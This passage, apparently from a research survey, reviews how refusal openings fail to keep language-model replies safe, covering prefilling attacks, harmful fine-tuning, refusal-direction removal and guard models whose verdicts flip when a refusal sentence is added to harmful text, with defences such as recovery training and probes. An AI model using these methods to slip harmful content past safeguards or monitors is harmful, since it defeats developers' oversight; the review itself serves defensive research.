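If a refusal opening secured the rest of a reply, models would hardly ever refuse a harmful request and then answer it. Every defence that works through the opening depends on how far this holds. Let R mean that a reply opens with a refusal, and H that it contains harmful content. The chance of a harmful reply is then

$$P(H) = P(R)\,P(H \mid R) + P(\neg R)\,P(H \mid \neg R)$$

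Training that makes refusal openings more probable raises P(R). Even if P(R) reaches 1, harmful replies still occur at the rate P(H | R).

*No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimated these terms for the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 300 harmful requests. The model refused 90.7% of them. When the researchers supplied a refusal opening, the model gave harmful content 3.7% of the time, compared with 87% after an opening that didn't refuse. So a refusal opening protects an ordinary aligned model well, much as it protected the base models that Qi and colleagues tested.

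But this model opens with a refusal about ten times as often as with anything else, so even a small failure rate after refusals produces a sizable number of harmful replies. By the formula, refusals followed by harmful content would add 3.3 percentage points to the attack success rate and all other replies would add 8.1, so about 29% of the harmful replies would begin with a refusal. This estimate is rough because the formula's total of 11.4% is higher than the 8.7% measured when the model wrote its own openings. The supplied openings evidently led to harm somewhat more often than the model's own.

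### Telling the mixed patterns apart

The annotation guide by Rao and colleagues sorts replies by whether they answer the request in the end, not by how they begin.

| Pattern | Label in the guide | Where the pivot falls |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, then an answer | Compliance | After the refusal |
| Answer with warnings or disclaimers | Compliance | Early or late, depending on where the warning is |
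| Help with some parts of the request and refusal of others | Refusal | Nowhere, if the model refuses all the harmful parts |
| Answer, then a refusal | No category of its own | Before the refusal |

When a model refuses and then complies, that is evidence against the idea that opening with a refusal keeps the rest of the reply safe. An answer that follows a disclaimer is not, because a disclaimer doesn't imply that the model will withhold anything. The two kinds of opening can be hard to tell apart in practice, since one such as "I can't encourage this, but" could be either.

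Partial refusals, which the guide calls selective, can look like recoveries. If a user asks for a poem and for something dangerous, the model may write the poem and then decline the rest. The reply begins by complying and ends by refusing, but it isn't a recovery because the model never started on the harmful part.

Judges also differ on partial answers. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) instructs its judge to count a reply as compliance if it expresses concern but still gives the content, which matches the guide. The judge must also count partial answers that include harmful details as compliance. A reply that gave harmful details for one part of a request and refused another would therefore count as compliance under these instructions but as a refusal under the guide.

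### How often each pattern occurs

Published figures cover different kinds of requests, and most measure these patterns indirectly. The clearest sign of a recent model refusing and then answering is in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), which drew on a pool of 7,664 prompts, about 77% of them harmless. A list of refusal phrases marked 32.8% of the replies from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini as refusals, but the study's judging procedure found only 20.9%, so at least 11.9% of the replies matched the list without being judged refusals. According to the paper, this is because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. Most of these replies were probably harmless, since most of the requests were.

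*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, reports that models complied 21% of the time, 17% fully and 4% partially. About a fifth of the compliance was partial, but the figure doesn't show whether the refusal or the answer came first in those replies.

Disclaimers are much more common. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) reports them in 60.3% of replies from Grok 3, 53.0% from Qwen3 30B and 45.4% from DeepSeek-V3. These percentages cover all replies, including harmless ones, in conversations meant to draw out harmful content, so the rate among harmful replies alone could be higher or lower. All three models were relatively easy to jailbreak, so frequent disclaimers are not a sign of strong safety training.

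Replies that begin to comply and then refuse seem to be rare. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) came across them in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* while building a method to preserve refusals when a model picks its tokens more randomly. The method checks whether the model's most likely reply begins with a known refusal phrase, and returns that reply if it does. It misses refusals that begin differently, so Howard and colleagues examined 766 refusals that the check or a variant of it had missed.

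These were among 8,512 refusals by seven models to a mixture of harmful and harmless requests. Two Claude models labelled the 766 replies independently, and one of the researchers settled the disagreements. Only 31 replies, or 0.36% of the refusals, began by complying and then refused. In 29 of these, the model refused before giving any requested content, usually right after offering to help. The refusal began a median of 22 tokens into the reply.

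Only two of these 29 replies gave any of the requested content before refusing, and that content may not have been harmful, so a refusal at token 22 does not show that the model recovered. The study could have missed real recoveries, because it cut replies off at 128 tokens and examined only those that a panel of three guard models had classified as refusals by vote. If a model gave several paragraphs of harmful content before stopping, the panel would probably have classified the reply as compliance.

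### Refusal openings after harmful fine-tuning

Ordinary aligned models usually complete a refusal they have begun, but fine-tuning can change this. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two copies of the aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples each. One set of examples contained harmful answers, and the other gave the model a different identity. Both copies then answered most harmful requests.

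To see whether the copies could still complete a refusal, the researchers had the original model write five refusals to each test request. They cut these to various lengths, supplied them as openings and let the fine-tuned copies continue. A guard model judged whether the continuations were unsafe. The researchers divided the number of unsafe replies after a refusal opening by the number with no opening supplied:

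$$\text{normalised unsafe rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe replies after a refusal opening}}{\text{unsafe replies with no opening supplied}}$$

A rate of 0% would mean that the opening always made the rest of the reply safe, and 100% would mean that it made no difference. Even with openings of up to 50 tokens, the rate stayed around 50%. Fifty tokens are enough for a refusal and a sentence or two of reasons, so the copies often gave unsafe content after what could have been a complete reply. A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that encouraged safe behaviour helped only a little.

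The base version of Llama-2-7B did far better in the test by Qi and colleagues, even though it had no safety training. With their longest refusal opening, its normalised rate of harmful replies was only about 3%. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Qi and colleagues counted only the most harmful replies, but these differences seem unlikely to explain such a large gap. Fine-tuning apparently removed the refusal opening and also weakened the base model's tendency to continue a refusal once one has begun.

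The copy with the new identity was worse at completing refusals than the copy trained on harmful answers. But its internal activity still separated harmful requests from harmless ones about as well as the original model's, so an inability to recognise harm can't be the main reason it completed fewer refusals. Tian and colleagues similarly found that models could retain information about harm after they stopped refusing.

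Kazdan and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can also teach a model to refuse first and then answer. Defences that secure only the opening offer little protection against this. If the original aligned model writes the first sentence and the fine-tuned model writes the rest, P(R) may be close to 1, but P(H | R) still depends on the fine-tuned model. Strong limits on how far fine-tuning can change the first five tokens have the same weakness, because a model trained to refuse first doesn't need to change them.

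### Errors of phrase matching

Phrase matching is the easiest way to count refusals, but it can badly misclassify replies that refuse and then comply. *Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) counts a reply as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "sorry". Under this rule, a stock apology followed by 400 harmful tokens counts as a refusal, as does a complete harmful answer that ends by apologising for its length.

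Longer lists of phrases don't solve the problem. The list that Rao and colleagues tested detected refusals much less reliably than WildGuard. It includes general warnings such as "It is illegal to" and "please refrain", which are just as likely to appear in an answer with a disclaimer as in a refusal.

Phrase matching also misses refusals with unusual wording. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, labelled 50 replies from a model that reasons before answering and compared their labels with those from phrase matching and a guard model. Phrase matching correctly classified every reply that complied but only 36% of the refusals, for an overall accuracy of 68%. These figures imply that 25 of the replies were refusals and that phrase matching missed 16 of them. The guard model was 86% accurate overall and performed similarly on both kinds of reply.

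The two errors don't reliably cancel out, because models differ in how they refuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports a refusal rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 of 7.0% by phrase matching and 11.5% when replies were judged. The phrase-matching rate was lower because the model words its refusals conversationally. GPT-5 mini refused nearly five times as often as Opus 5 by phrase matching, but less than twice as often by the judged rates.

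Even within a single model, a change in the wording of refusals can look like a change in safety. Howard and colleagues sampled replies from Qwen2.5-7B to harmful requests that it normally refuses, at temperatures of 1 and 2. Temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is. At the higher temperature, the share of replies with a conventional refusal opening fell from 72.5% to 47.3%, but coherent replies that did not refuse rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%. Most of the other replies were refusals in different words, so counting only conventional openings would wrongly suggest that the model had lost a third of its refusals.

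### Guard models and the refusal-cue shortcut

Guard models read the whole reply, but Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, suspected that many miss harmful content that follows a refusal because of their training data. WildGuardMix, the dataset behind WildGuard, contains 21,286 replies to harmful requests. Of these, 10,651 are labelled as refusals, and none of those is also labelled harmful. In GR-Train, the dataset for the GuardReasoner family of guards, 114 of 19,750 refusals are labelled harmful. A guard trained on such data could learn to treat refusal wording as a sign that the reply is safe.

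The zero is not very surprising, because the guide counts a refusal followed by an answer as compliance. Any such replies with harmful content should be among the dataset's 8,341 harmful compliances. In Rao and colleagues' prompt for labelling with GPT-4, the question about harm also applies only to replies that do not refuse. If they used this prompt for the training data, a refusal would be very unlikely to be labelled harmful.

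The audit counts labels, so it doesn't show how many of the 8,341 harmful replies contain a refusal phrase. Few may contain one, since Rao and colleagues obtained many of the dataset's compliant replies by instructing models to comply. The association that Feng and colleagues suspected could well exist, but the audit alone doesn't establish it.

Their experiment is better evidence. They took 282 replies that human annotators had judged harmful and added one sentence to each, without changing anything else. They tried three refusal sentences and three controls: an announcement that the requested information follows, a remark that the topic involves safety, and an unrelated fact about France. A guard counted as failing on a reply if any of the three sentences in a set changed its verdict from harmful to unharmful. The table gives the results for sentences added at the start, as percentages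 of the 282 replies.

| Guard model | Harmful replies caught with no added sentence | Verdicts flipped by refusal sentences | Verdicts flipped by control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 67.38% | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 74.11% | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 64.18% | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 75.53% | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.60% | 8.87% | 4.96% |
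| Llama Guard 3 8B | 62.41% | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 81.21% | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | 71.28% | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 64.89% | 4.93% | 3.55% |

WildGuard's result is worse than 37.72% suggests, because that figure is a share of all the harmful replies, including those the guard had already missed. It caught 67.38% of them at first, so the refusal sentences flipped 56% of its correct verdicts. One sentence with an apology followed by a complete refusal was enough to produce this result. The apology alone flipped only 7.12% of verdicts, so the guard was responding to more than politeness. At the other end of the table, refusal sentences flipped hardly more verdicts than the controls did.

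The three guards trained on WildGuardMix or GR-Train are among the four most affected. The two Nemotron guards, which were the least affected, were trained on a dataset with 5,200 additional safe replies that offer alternatives, explain harms or change the subject as well as refusing. This is consistent with training data being the cause, but the guards also differ in size and in the models they started from. Smaller guards generally did worse than larger ones from the same family. A cleaner test would be to train the same guard twice, with and without harmful replies that begin with a refusal.

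The shortcut affects refusal labels too. Under the guide, a harmful answer should still be labelled as compliance after a refusal is added. But for 51.5% of the harmful replies, at least one of the three refusal sentences made WildGuard change its label from compliance to refusal. Refusal sentences that made WildGuard label a harmful reply harmless also changed the label from compliance to refusal in only 61.6% of cases.

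Refusal sentences at the end of a reply also flipped 19.6% of WildGuard's verdicts and 23.8% of the smaller Llama Guard 3's. With Llama Guard 3, they flipped more verdicts at the end than at the start. A guard may therefore classify a reply as safe because it ends with a refusal, even if the model has already given all the harmful content. Researchers who test whether a model can stop partway need a judge that also assesses the text before the refusal.

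Feng and colleagues removed much of the fault without retraining the guards by switching off a small set of internal components associated with the shortcut. Across seven guards, the average share of verdicts flipped at the start fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, while F1 for recognising genuine refusals changed by at most 2.1 points. Researchers who kept their old replies could rejudge them with a corrected guard.

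In studies of depth, this error excludes replies in which harm starts late. If a judge calls a harmful reply safe because it opens with a refusal, the reply is assigned no pivot and drops out of the average. The attack success rate is then too low, and the average pivot is probably too early. The same error may account for some of the apparent rarity of refusals followed by compliance. The panel that Howard and colleagues used included WildGuard and a Qwen3Guard model. Their closer look covered only refusals that had slipped past the method's checks, so it would usually have missed any harmful answer with a conventional refusal opening that the panel mistook for a refusal.

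### What a late pivot after a refusal can mean

If a reply refuses for 40 tokens and then becomes harmful, its pivot position is 41, compared with 1 for a reply that is harmful from the start. Even so, safety training may have had no effect on whether the model would comply.

The refusal may be a stock phrase that the model associates with sensitive topics, even when it is going to answer. Some evidence suggests that refusing is separate from the wording of a refusal. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. It predicted almost perfectly whether the most likely reply would be a refusal, with an AUC between 0.992 and 0.996 for all seven models. Researchers could apply the same kind of classifier to replies that refuse and then comply. If it predicted compliance for most of them,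 the refusal phrase probably had little to do with whether the model would answer.

A trained habit of refusing first would look much the same in a single reply, but it should also appear when the request is harmless. If a model refuses to explain how to boil an egg and then explains it, the refusal is just how it begins answers. GPT-5 mini may have a mild form of this habit. However, some of the harmless prompts in that study resemble harmful ones, so its openings could also be stock phrases triggered by the topic.

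The judge may also have made a mistake. A model can refuse the harmful part of a request and then help with a harmless part on the same subject, and a judge may label that help harmful because of its subject. Judging the text after the refusal separately would catch some of these errors. It would also help with the opposite error, in which the judge misses real harm because the reply contains a refusal, provided the judge still sees the original request.

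A late pivot is evidence about how deep safety training goes only if the model genuinely refused and then abandoned the refusal. In that case, the classifier would predict a refusal from the prompt, the model would rarely refuse harmless requests in this way, and a careful reader would still find harm after the pivot. Even then, the 40 tokens would only show how long one refusal lasted. They would not show whether the model would have stopped after writing 40 tokens of harmful text.

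## Making models stop after harmful text has begun

If ordinary safety data contain no examples of a model starting a harmful reply and then stopping, developers can write some. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2024, and most later methods either extend their idea or try to do without it.

### Training on recovery examples

A recovery example consists of a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The refusal comes right after those k tokens, often before the harmful sentence is finished: "[First few words of a harmful answer] I cannot fulfill your request. [Reason.]"

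During training, the model receives the request and the harmful tokens as input, but only the refusal's tokens count towards the loss. This trains the model to refuse after the harmful tokens without training it to write them.

A model trained only on refusals might start refusing everything. Qi and colleagues therefore added ordinary instructions x′ with answers y′ that Llama-2-7B-Chat had written before the new training. The objective combines the two kinds of data:

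$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

They set α to 0.2. They set k to 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise drew it uniformly from 1 to 100. Recovery examples therefore carried about a tenth of the weight. Varying k matters because a model trained only on examples with 20 harmful tokens could learn to refuse only at token 21.

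With only 256 harmful requests in the training data, the attack success rate on Llama-2 fell from 42.1% to 2.8% when the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, and from 57.0% to 4.5% when the first 40 were supplied. The KL divergence from the base model also rose over the later tokens of harmful answers. Llama-2's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

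All the openings in this test were shorter than the longest ones in training, so the test shows that the model learned what the examples demonstrate, but not how well that behaviour generalises. An attack that adds a computer-optimised string to the end of the request is a harder test, because the model then writes its own opening. The attack's success rate on AdvBench fell from 65.6% to 19.0%, a big improvement but not complete protection.

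### A switch at every position

Each recovery example shows the model one switch from harmful text to refusal. Yuan and colleagues get many more from the same answer with a method they call DeRTa, short for decoupled refusal training. Its loss for one request is

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{sorry} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

The first term uses a recovery example, in which the harmful answer is cut off at a random point. The second trains the model to predict "sorry" at every position in that answer. A 300-token answer therefore gives the model 300 examples of switching to a refusal, with little extra compute, because a transformer makes predictions for all positions in one pass. The recovery example teaches the model how to continue after "sorry".

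Yuan and colleagues tested the two terms separately on Llama 3 70B, using four attacks that change only the prompt and two that need access to the model itself.

| Training | Average ASR, prompt-only attacks | Average ASR, attacks with model access |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 63.6% | 84.5% |
| With harmful openings before refusals | 55.8% | 30.5% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 17.6% | 8.5% |
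| With both | 11.8% | 3.0% |

The gap between the terms was widest for an attack in which the harmful request becomes apparent only partway through the reply. Recovery examples did not reduce the attack's success rate (88.0%, compared with 86.0% for ordinary refusals), while the "sorry" term cut it to 28.0%. This could be because the model learned to detect harm throughout the reply, or simply because it got hundreds of times as much training in refusing.

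The model trained with the "sorry" term often refused late, with a refusal word after the 30th token in 22.3% of its responses. A second count by Yuan and colleagues suggests that few of these refusals were recoveries from harmful text. They rescored the replies so that any harmful step made a reply a failure, even if an apology followed, and the average attack success rate rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%. In nearly all the safe replies, then, the model had stopped before giving anything harmful. The text before a late refusal in these replies was usually harmless, so the refusal shows how far into a reply the model can refuse but gives little evidence of whether it can break off harmful text.

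Making "sorry" likely in so many places also makes the model refuse more safe prompts. It refused 64.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 18.8% with ordinary safety tuning. Adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data lowered the rate to 18.0% but raised the average ASR to 13.2%. That 18.0% was measured on the remaining XSTest prompts, which are very similar to the ones used in training, so the refusal rate on other borderline requests could well be higher.

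### Suppressing the base model's preferences

Bach and colleagues deepen alignment without showing the model any recoveries. Their method, targeted completion, builds on the idea that safety training moved the model in the right direction at later positions but stopped too soon. It trains a student model to imitate a teacher whose scores exaggerate the difference between the aligned model and its base:

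$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\, z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\, z_{\text{base}}$$

If the aligned model gives a refusal token a score of 5 and the base model gives it 2, the teacher gives it 5.6. When the two models give a token the same score, the teacher gives it that score too.

A second term applies to harmful answers. At each position, it penalises the square of the student's score for each of the 100 tokens that the base model favours most strongly relative to the aligned model. The penalty is heavier where the base model favours a larger share of the vocabulary.

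The penalty is an odd choice. Squaring pulls every score towards zero, so it makes tokens with positive scores less likely but tokens with negative scores more likely. It also affects mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Perhaps the teacher accounts for much of the effect, or perhaps disrupting the usual flow of a harmful answer is enough to allow a refusal. Testing each term alone would help to settle this.

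The method lowered the success rate of prefilling on all four models tested, though unevenly: from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3-8B, and 85.9% to only 44.3% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Scores on general benchmarks changed by little more than a point. On Llama-2, Qi and colleagues' recovery examples did about as well, with a success rate of 0.8%.

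If these gains are confirmed, the lack of examples of recovery in the training data may not fully explain why models can't stop. The models may already have a tendency to stop that is too weak to make stopping more likely than the next harmful token.

### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

Recovery examples put the harmful text at the start of the reply. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* proposes training on harder cases, in which the harmful text interrupts a refusal. For each request, the method cuts a refusal at 32 random points and adds the same 50 harmful tokens after each cut. It then picks the version in which the current model is most likely to continue the harmful text, and trains the model to produce the refusal from there.

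To rank the 32 versions, it scores each partial reply τ by

$$\Phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\log \pi_\theta(h_{\text{next}} \mid \tau) \;-\; \max_{r'} \frac{1}{|r'|}\log \pi_\theta(r' \mid \tau)$$

where h_next is the next T tokens of the harmful answer and r′ ranges over four short ways to restart a refusal. Dividing by length gives an average per token. If the model gives the harmful tokens a typical probability of 0.5 and the best restart 0.05, the score is ln 10, or about 2.3. As the model improves, different versions come out on top, so training keeps moving to the places where it is weakest.

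The results below are for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with harmful passages of 50 and 100 tokens.

| Further training | ASR, start of reply, 50 tokens | ASR, start of reply, 100 tokens | ASR, inside a refusal, 50 tokens | ASR, inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Recovery examples | 9.0% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 34.3% |
| Insertion training | 11.0% | 21.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

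Insertion training worked best where its examples had put the harmful text. On Llama-2, it protected the start of the reply about as well as recovery examples did. On Gemma-2-9B, it protected the start somewhat less well, with an attack success rate of 29.2% after 100 tokens, compared with 22.6% for recovery examples. The comparison doesn't include training on a randomly chosen version, so it is unclear whether searching for the worst case helps more than varying where the harmful text appears.

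### Where recovery training fails

An obvious weakness of this training is harmful text longer than the training examples. In the insertion experiments, the recovery examples always had 50 harmful tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained this way, had an attack success rate of 4.2% after 50 harmful tokens, 20.6% after 75 and 29.0% after 100. Qi and colleagues varied the length up to 100 tokens, which should avoid such a sharp limit, but their training still included no examples longer than that.

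*Any-Depth Alignment* tested a version of Gemma-2-9B that had this kind of recovery training. After 500 harmful tokens, five times the longest opening used in training, the model refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of requests, depending on the test set. Undefended Gemma almost never refuses at that depth, so the training worked well beyond the lengths it covered, but it is still a poor safeguard against someone who can try again.

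The count includes only refusals within the next 50 tokens. If the model were equally likely to refuse at every token, a 58% refusal rate would imply a chance of about 1.7% per token, and 97% of replies would contain a refusal within 200 tokens. It seems more likely that the model refuses some requests promptly and others never, because the examples teach it to refuse at once. Testing with a longer window would show which is true.

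Further fine-tuning can also undo recovery training. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut this model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their own recovery-trained model withstood harmless fine-tuning better than the original did, though it was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data. The two results conflict less if, as seems likely, Qi and colleagues tested replies that the model began itself. In that case, fine-tuning could remove the newly learned recoveries but leave most of the older first-token refusals in place.

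#### Refusals on top, harmful tokens just below

*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a 2026 ICML paper, found that harmful continuations remain among the likelier next tokens after recovery training, so someone who controls token selection can still choose them.

Removing harmful tokens from the model's top candidates barely lowers the training loss. Suppose that after some harmful text, the refusal token has a probability of 98% and a harmful token has 1%. The loss on the refusal token is 0.020, and moving the harmful token's whole 1% to the refusal token would lower it by only 0.010. Measured by the loss, training is almost complete, even though the harmful token is still the second most likely in a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

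The paper proposes matching how the target distribution ranks tokens as well as the probabilities it gives them. In recovery data, the target is the same refusal whatever harmful text comes before it. A model that matched this target completely would therefore rank its next tokens as if the harmful text weren't there, and harmful continuations would presumably rank very low.

The proposed method, PRESTO, works towards this through attention, which gives every earlier token a weight at each position in the text. Tokens with more weight have more influence on the model's prediction. PRESTO regularises the attention on the supplied harmful tokens, which in effect discourages the model from relying on them. Without their influence, the model would be predicting from little more than the request, much as it does at the start of a reply, where its refusals are strongest.

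Across three open models, this improved the average StrongREJECT score under the paper's own attack by a factor of up to 4.7, though the typical gain may be much smaller. A possible drawback is that a model that has learned to disregard what it has already written can't use that text to recognize a harmful request. That text is sometimes the best evidence that a request is harmful, especially if the request looked innocent.

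#### Removing the refusal signal during training

Recovery examples may do little against attacks that act on the prompt. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on such examples and reduced the success rate of prefilling from 86.8% to 3.0%. But the success rate of the optimised-suffix attack rose from 24.0% to 50.0%. With ordinary refusal training, it was even higher, at 62.0%. The suffix test had only 100 requests, but the contrast with Llama-2, where the same kind of training helped, suggests that the benefit depends a lot on the model and the data.

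Xie and colleagues' own method, DeepRefusal, trains the model to refuse while its usual refusal signal is missing. To find the signal, they average the model's internal activity over harmful prompts, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract. This gives a candidate refusal direction for each layer and position. They keep the one that best makes the model refuse harmless requests when they add it, and comply with harmful ones when they remove it. With d as this direction, scaled to length 1, removing it from the activity a means computing

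$$a' = a - d\,(d^\top a)$$

During fine-tuning, the method removes the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens, each with probability p. The model must still refuse, so it has to find other ways of computing a refusal. Some examples also begin with 20 to 25 harmful tokens. The table shows how the results for Llama-3-8B depend on p. The last column is the percentage of harmless borderline requests that the model refused.

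| Training | ASR, prefilling | ASR, optimised suffix | ASR, refusal direction removed | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 82.7% | 62.0% | 83.5% | 39.5% |
| Recovery examples, p = 0 | 3.0% | 50.0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| Recovery examples, p = 0.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| Recovery examples, p = 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Training on recovery examples produced half as many false refusals as ordinary refusal training, perhaps because the harmful text makes it clearer to the model what it is refusing. Random removal added protection against the other attacks but made the model more cautious again. Neither part replaces the other. Without the harmful openings, prefilling attacks still succeeded against DeepRefusal 83.7% of the time. The model's conversation quality score also fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10, though ordinary refusal training led to most of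 the same drop.

### Discarding what the model has written

All these methods leave the harmful opening in the reply, but backtracking methods aim to remove it. A developer can reserve a special token that makes the surrounding software delete the reply so far and let the model start again. Training examples would then show a partial harmful reply followed by this token and a refusal.

Backtracking has an advantage over recovery examples because deleting the reply returns the model to the first token, with no harmful text to continue. The model therefore needs to learn only when to give the signal. But deletion comes too late if the user has already watched the text appear. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can also make the software ignore the signal, in which case the model might be no safer than one that never learned to stop.

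### Bringing the start of the reply back

*Any-Depth Alignment* gives the model a similar fresh start without deleting anything or changing its weights. At regular intervals, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far and adds the assistant header to the end.

In the simpler version of the defence, the model then writes up to 20 tokens in the copy. If they contain a refusal, the software shows it to the user and ends the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and the original reply continues unchanged. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens, compared with less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens without it.

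The other version reads the model's internal activity at one of the header's tokens, without waiting for the model to write. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of that activity and compares it with a threshold. To train the probes, the researchers cut 22,000 harmless replies and 11,000 harmful ones to 500 tokens and inserted the header every 25 tokens, which gave about 600,000 training examples. The probes classified more than 99.5% of the held-out examples correctly.

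With the probe, refusal rates stayed close to 100% in all the open models tested at every depth up to 2,500 tokens. The table compares defences for Gemma-2-9B. The middle column gives the range over four sets of harmful requests, and the last column is for the safe prompts in XSTest.

| Defence | Refusals after 500 harmful tokens | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0–1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% | 12.8% |
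| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 95.0–99.2% | 20.6% |
| Separate guard model (Llama Guard 4 12B) | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% |
| Header, then the model's own refusal | 79.2–93.6% | 6.2% |
| Header, then the linear probe | 99.7–100.0% | 0.4% |

The false-refusal figures aren't all comparable. With no defence, the figure counts Gemma's own refusals. For recovery training, the paper says the figure is the increase over the original model, which would make the total slightly more than twice the figure shown. For the other defences, the figure counts prompts on which any check raised an alarm. The probe's 0.4% therefore seems to come on top of the 14.0% that Gemma refuses anyway, and doesn't mean that the defence makes Gemma less cautious. On seven ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics and programming, the probe raised no false alarms in four and flagged at most 1.8% of questions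 in the others.

Those low rates are more impressive than the 99.5% accuracy, because a long reply is checked many times. A 1,000-token reply checked every 25 tokens gets 40 checks. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 18% of harmless replies of that length would be cut off. The rates on the benchmarks were far lower, so false alarms must be rarer on such questions or come in clusters.

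According to the paper's appendix, the harmful replies in the training data came from the same fine-tuned GPT model as the harmful openings in the 500-token test, while the harmless replies came from other collections. A probe could therefore score well partly by recognising that model's style. The probe probably does more than this, since it also worked on harmful replies that the tested models wrote themselves under four prompt-based attacks. On Gemma-2-9B, it reduced the attacks' average success rate from over 50% to 2%. A test with harmful and harmless text from the same model would still be more convincing than the 99.5% result.

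The check is fast because it reuses computations the model has already done. It takes about 25 milliseconds however long the reply is, while a separate guard model needed almost 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token reply. The user may still see some harmful text before the next check. The defence works only where the developer controls the software, such as on a company's servers, so it does not protect models whose weights anyone can download.

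### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model may continue a harmful answer because it doesn't detect that the text is harmful, or it may detect the harm and continue anyway. In the first case, training needs to teach the model what harmful text looks like, and in the second it only needs to strengthen the link between detecting harm and refusing.

Some research on prompts suggests that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* reports that Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness represented at the tokens of the user's instruction, and refusal at the tokens that follow it, which include the assistant header. Tian and colleagues' work on fine-tuned models also suggests this separation, since their models still contained information about harm after they had stopped refusing.

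*Any-Depth Alignment* extends this into the reply. Its clearest case is a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Inserting the header and letting this model write restored relatively few refusals, but the probe still separated harmful from harmless text almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the probe still caught about 90% of harmful openings with Gemma and nearly all of them with Llama-2. In both cases, the model's internal state still indicated that the text was harmful, but the model mostly didn't refuse.

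A probe can find information that a model never uses, though, so evidence from interventions is stronger. Xie and colleagues could switch refusals on and off by adding or removing one direction, which shows that this direction affects what the model does. Inserting the header is also an intervention. In one example with Gemma-2, internal features associated with refusing were almost inactive throughout the harmful text, then became strongly active at the inserted header, after which the model refused. The harmful text hadn't changed, so an inability to detect harm can't explain why the model had continued.

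A failure to act is therefore the better description, but it is incomplete. The signal for harm was weaker at the reply's own tokens, where the model chooses what to write next, and for Llama-3.1-8B it became harder to read as the reply got longer. The model may be able to judge the text whenever a header arrives but not do so while it is writing. In that case, it would be too simple to say that the model knows its answer is harmful. It has what it needs to work this out, but ordinary training encouraged it to do so only at the start of a turn.

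The recovery results fit this reading fairly well. The 256 requests are probably too few to teach Llama-2 what counts as harmful, but they might be enough to teach it to use its existing judgement at a new point in the reply. It seems to have learned this rather crudely, given how much protection it lost when the harmful text came in the middle of a refusal.

Researchers could check this by training probes on the reply's own tokens before and after recovery training, using harmful and harmless text written by a single model. If the probes detected harm much more accurately after recovery training, the training would have taught the model to judge harm while writing. If their accuracy stayed the same but refusals rose, the judgement would already have been available, and the training would only have strengthened the model's response to it. If refusals rose just as much after harmless text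 in the same style, the model would have learned to react to the style of the training examples.

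## Models that reason first or do not write from left to right

Most of the models described so far begin their answer with the first token they write. Many newer models first write a reasoning trace, a passage between special tokens in which they work through the request. For these models, "the first few tokens" could mean the start of the trace or the start of the answer. In the FAR.AI study, the effect of prefilling depended on which of the two it supplied.

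### Harm in the trace, the answer or both

Suppose a model writes an 800-token reasoning trace and then a 200-token answer. Any harmful content in the trace occupies tokens 301 to 400, and any in the answer occupies the answer's tokens 21 to 170.

| Where the harm is | Pivot, whole output | Share, whole output | Pivot, answer alone | Share, answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
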